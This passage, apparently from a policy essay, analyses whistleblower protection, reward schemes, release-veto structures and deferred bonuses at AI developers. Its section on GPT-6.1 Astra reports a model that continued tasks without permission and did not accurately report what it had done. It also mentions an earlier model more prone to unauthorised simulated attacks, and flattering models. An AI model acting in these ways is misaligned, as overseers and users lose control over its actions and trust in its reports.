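| Legal protection | 10 | 3 | 9% | 26% |
| Legal protection and a reward of 2 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 8% |
| Escrow | 10 | 5 | 0% | 57% |
| Escrow, if joint reporters are safer | 10 | 2 | 0% | 19% |

Anonymous reporting is much less useful if managers can't ask the reporter what she saw. A form that lets both sides exchange messages without revealing her name would avoid this problem. But on a team of three, managers may guess from the report's details who wrote it.

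Escrow, which keeps a report sealed until a second person files one, works very well for two witnesses. Filing has no consequences for a tester unless her colleague also files, and then both get what they wanted, so each may as well file. With ten witnesses, escrow can work worse than ordinary reporting, because two people have to come forward instead of one, and each tester hopes that two others will. Her own report matters only if exactly one colleague has filed. In that case of many witnesses, escrow helps only if it also makes reporting safer, for example because managers find two people harder to disbelieve. A tester who was the only witness would have her report stay sealed, so she should be able to set a date on which it opens anyway.

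Legal protection reduces the cost to our engineer only as far as she trusts it. If her company dismissed her in month 24 and a court later compensated her for lost salary but not for the rise in the share price, she would still bear most of her $4.32 million loss.

### What employees may say, and to whom

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back employees' vested equity. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing that equity. The agreement also barred them from disclosing the promise. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company then released most former employees from the promise. But a threat can silence people even if no one carries it out, and we can't know how many kept quiet because of this one.

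The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to drop such clauses and let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. When a policy is unpublished, outsiders can't check its terms, which makes it harder for employees to judge the protection it promises.

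California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees since 1 January 2026. The law covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month and brief their directors every quarter.

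SB 53's protections are limited. An engineer who works on a product and happens to find a danger may not count as safety staff. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the law's list of recipients for reports, so it probably didn't protect what Korbak told METR before OpenAI dismissed him. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident, so ordinary flattery doesn't qualify.

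SB 53 gives some published promises legal force by requiring large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with this California law. The framework makes one subsidiary responsible for that compliance and another, in Ireland, responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. An OpenAI safety employee who reports a breach of the framework therefore has a better legal position than one who reports a breach of the Model Spec.

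The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including employees, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, who could include raters at a data vendor. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Workers can go straight to the authorities and, in limited circumstances, to the public. But they need reasonable grounds to believe that someone broke the law, and breaking a promise about flattery may not be illegal.

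The proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act would help with some of these cases. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. They would have six years to bring a claim. The Legal 500 cites chatbots that encouraged users' delusions as a reason the bill matters. Severe flattery might therefore be covered, though a court would have to decide when flattery becomes a public danger.

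Congress has little time to pass Grassley's bill, because unpassed bills lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but it is unclear what they will do about AI. Congress could also displace California's law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a proposal to override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of one of its authors said the proposal would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. Saxena lists risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews among the duties in the companion safety bill, but not protection for employees. If Congress replaced the state laws without passing Grassley's bill, some employees could end up with less protection than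 they have now.

### Do rewards bring more and better reports?

Grassley's bill offers no reward, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The best-known evidence for rewards is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, people who expose false claims against the government can often collect a share of the money recovered.

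Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so this comparison doesn't prove that money caused the gap. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards had produced more frivolous cases. They also found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee claimed to have been dismissed, pushed out or given significantly different duties after reporting.

British regulators were less favourable to rewards. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority advised against introducing them, and said they had no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. The SEC's figures give some support to their warning about quality. The commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them.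 The total is therefore almost useless as a measure of success, although this doesn't show that the other tips were bad.

Rewards for reporting AI breaches would have to be funded by large penalties. SB 53 allows a maximum of $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. If the engineer in month 24 thinks reporting carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss from reporting is $216,000. Considering only money, reporting is worthwhile if she is at least 72% sure of winning the award. If the maximum penalty were $10 million, it would be worthwhile even if she were only about 7% sure. Larger rewards can therefore lead employees to report breaches they would otherwise keep to themselves, but also to report suspicions that are little more than guesses.

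A regulator can limit speculative reports by paying only for evidence that leads to a penalty, as the SEC does. Such awards would work better for reports of a hidden test result or a false statement to the government than for a tester's impression that a model seems slightly off. They would also do little to stop a model's release, because a whistleblower may wait years for an award.

### Who can hold back a model?

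A report can prevent harm only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. Suppose each of two reviewers, judging independently, would block 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If either can block a release, they block 96% of dangerous models and 19% of safe ones. If both must agree to block it, those figures fall to 64% and 1%. A company that wants to avoid delays will prefer the second rule, even though the first protects users better.

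Neither rule applies at OpenAI. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group assess severe risks and recommend what to do. The chief executive, or a delegate the chief executive chooses, makes every final decision about release. Executives can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". They also appoint its members for one-year terms, so a member who often opposes launches may not be reappointed.

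OpenAI's board can overrule the company's executives. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company resolves the committee's safety concerns. The committee needs to know about a problem before it can use this power. The framework lets it demand reports from executives, but a tester who could warn the committee directly wouldn't have to rely on executives to pass the warning on.

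Anthropic and Google DeepMind have arranged this differently in their published policies:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| What they consider | The advisory group's recommendation | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A safety case, meaning a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
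| Who oversees them | A board committee that can reverse the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which learn of the decision before the company proceeds | Not specified |

Anthropic's officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group, because Anthropic's policy makes approving releases part of the job. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who, unlike the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has a large personal interest in the company's success. The 2025 policy let staff report breaches to the officer anonymously, and sensibly required a way to reach the board if the report concerned the officer himself.

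Developers change these documents often. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A rule restrains executives less if they can change it before the next launch. OpenAI now promises to show the board's safety committee any material changes to its governance framework and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days, so staff could at least learn that a rule had changed, though perhaps only after a launch.

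Reporting lines matter as much as formal powers. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, when its head, Johannes Heidecke, left. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* ("new shake-up at the AI giant", in Turkish) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wanted safety engineers to have a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. This could help, because early objections are easier to act on. But the safety team's manager now also has research goals to meet, and she may have to choose between research and safety when they conflict. Giving the safety team a separate line to the board would reduce this risk and keep the benefit of early involvement.

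The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is meant to influence these arrangements through what it calls a healthy risk culture. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to promote this culture. The code lists possible signs of success, such as staff being able to challenge decisions about risk and risk assessors having enough independence and suitable incentives. Other signs are that employees say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns, and that the company tells them about its whistleblower policy every year. The survey is particularly useful because it measures the risk that testers believe they face. But these are only examples, so a company can sign the code without adopting any particular one.

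The power to stop a release also doesn't cover what a company does with a model beforehand. Mills reports a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future models for internal use only, and notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A veto on public release would not have prevented that attack. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. Someone therefore needs the power to stop work at each of these stages.

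### Why OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra

On the same day in September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The announcement came one day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and it did not always accurately report what it had done.

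Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was, however, less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

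In April 2025, managers had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. This time the safety team had measurements showing that the new model did worse than the old one, and a standard to compare them with. OpenAI had also promised in May 2025 to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Shelving the model is the clearest public sign that it has kept that promise, although it may have done so mainly for other reasons.

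Circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to hold back. It had begun releasing GPT‑6 Astra only weeks earlier, so customers still had a strong new model. The attack on Hugging Face and several later incidents had also made another failure much more damaging to the company. Suppose releasing the model was worth 20 to OpenAI, and a serious incident would normally do 100 in damage. If tests raised the estimated chance of an incident from 5% to 15%, the expected damage would rise from 5 to 15, and the release would still be worthwhile. If public anger had raised the damage from an incident to 300, the same test results would raise the expected damage from 15 to 45, and the release would no longer be worthwhile.

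The fault was also one that customers dislike. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. Users, by contrast, liked the flattering model. The company may therefore have put the test results ahead of the launch partly because doing so served both safety and sales. A company might decide differently about a fault that brings people back every day.

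OpenAI's standard had not kept every such fault out of its released models. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT‑6 Astra, the model already on sale, more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The simulations involved no real targets, and the public version of a model may have extra safeguards. Still, a company that judges each model against the previous one could accept a poor standard because the previous model was no better. A fixed limit that could be changed only with the board's approval would be harder to relax in this way.

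### Bonuses that a company can take back

A manager who earns a bonus at launch may have spent it by the time a fault appears. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks defer part of senior staff's bonuses and recover money from people responsible for serious failures. An AI company could defer and recover launch bonuses in the same way.

Suppose a manager gets a $100,000 bonus for launching now or $90,000 for launching after another month of testing. The chance of a serious fault is 15% without the extra testing and 3% with it. If the company pays him at once, he launches now. Suppose instead that he loses the whole bonus if a fault comes to light within two years. If every fault comes to light in that time, launching now is worth $85,000 on average and waiting is worth $87,300, so he waits. If only half do, launching now is worth $92,500 and waiting $88,650, so he launches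 now.

The deferral period therefore has to be long enough for the harm to appear, which might take years for emotional dependence. The company also has to be willing to cancel or take back the pay. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The board took back or cancelled more than $130 million in pay from two former executives, but only after regulators had fined the bank and the scandal had become public.

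The evidence from banking is mixed. In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann found that top executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out a combined total of about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales in the years before both banks collapsed. The executives lost a great deal in the collapse, but much of their pay was already safe. In *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (2015), Bennett, Güntay and Unal found that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives held more deferred pay and pensions relative to shares. However, more cautious banks may have chosen to pay their executives this way.

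The results of one experiment are less encouraging. For *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper had Indian loan officers assess real loan applications under different pay terms. Officers examined applications more carefully when their rewards depended on how the loans performed, but deferring payment by three months weakened the effect. People who value money less when it arrives next year will also care less about losing it. In a theoretical paper, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find that very strict deferral rules backfire because the bank changes the rest of the manager's contract in response.

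At an AI developer, a deferral rule meant to make managers careful could also keep testers quiet, because an employee who forfeits deferred pay when the company dismisses her has the same problem as the engineer in month 24. The company can avoid this by letting people keep their deferred pay when they leave for any reason, and taking it back only if an independent panel finds that they hid or ignored a fault. It should also apply the rule only to people who decide on releases, since testers have no launch bonus to put at risk.

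### Can payment weaken the wish to do right?

Some people report a fault because they think it is the right thing to do. Economists and psychologists have long worried that paying them could weaken this motive, an effect they call crowding out. A small fine can have a similar effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Roughly twice as many parents then came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service they could buy without guilt. A tester who faces a small penalty for skipping a search might likewise feel free to skip it and accept the penalty.

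Small rewards can also backfire. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same researchers sent pairs of Israeli students door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs paid an amount equal to 1% of what they raised collected 154, and pairs paid 10% collected 219. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), Mellström and Johannesson offered Swedes about $7 to become blood donors. Among women, the share who agreed fell from 52% to 30%, but it recovered when they could give the money to charity. The offer had no significant effect on men.

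In *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013), however, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed larger field studies of real donations and found that 18 of 19 incentives had increased donations. People who say money puts them off may also be protecting their image in front of a researcher. Unlike most blood donors, a tester who reports a fault may be risking their career, and could lose far more than $7. Compensating the tester for that loss is less like paying for a good deed than a bonus would be.

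The most relevant experiments are on whistleblowing. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) set up a small laboratory firm whose manager could break the law for profit at the public's expense. Financial rewards made employees considerably more likely to report him and did not substantially weaken the effect of social approval. In *The Incentives Matrix*, a survey experiment with about 2,000 people, Feldman and Lobel (2010) found more evidence of rewards crowding out moral motives. When participants found the misconduct seriously immoral, a reward added little and a small one could do harm, while a legal duty to report worked well. Money mattered more when the misconduct troubled them less. Both studies are limited, because the survey participants only said what they would do and the laboratory employees risked only a few dollars.

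A company should therefore be wary of offering a tester $200 for each fault she reports. It could instead make finding and reporting faults part of her salaried duties. If she then loses a bonus or a promotion because she delayed a launch, the company can restore it. This would compensate her without suggesting that she was paid to reach a particular judgment.
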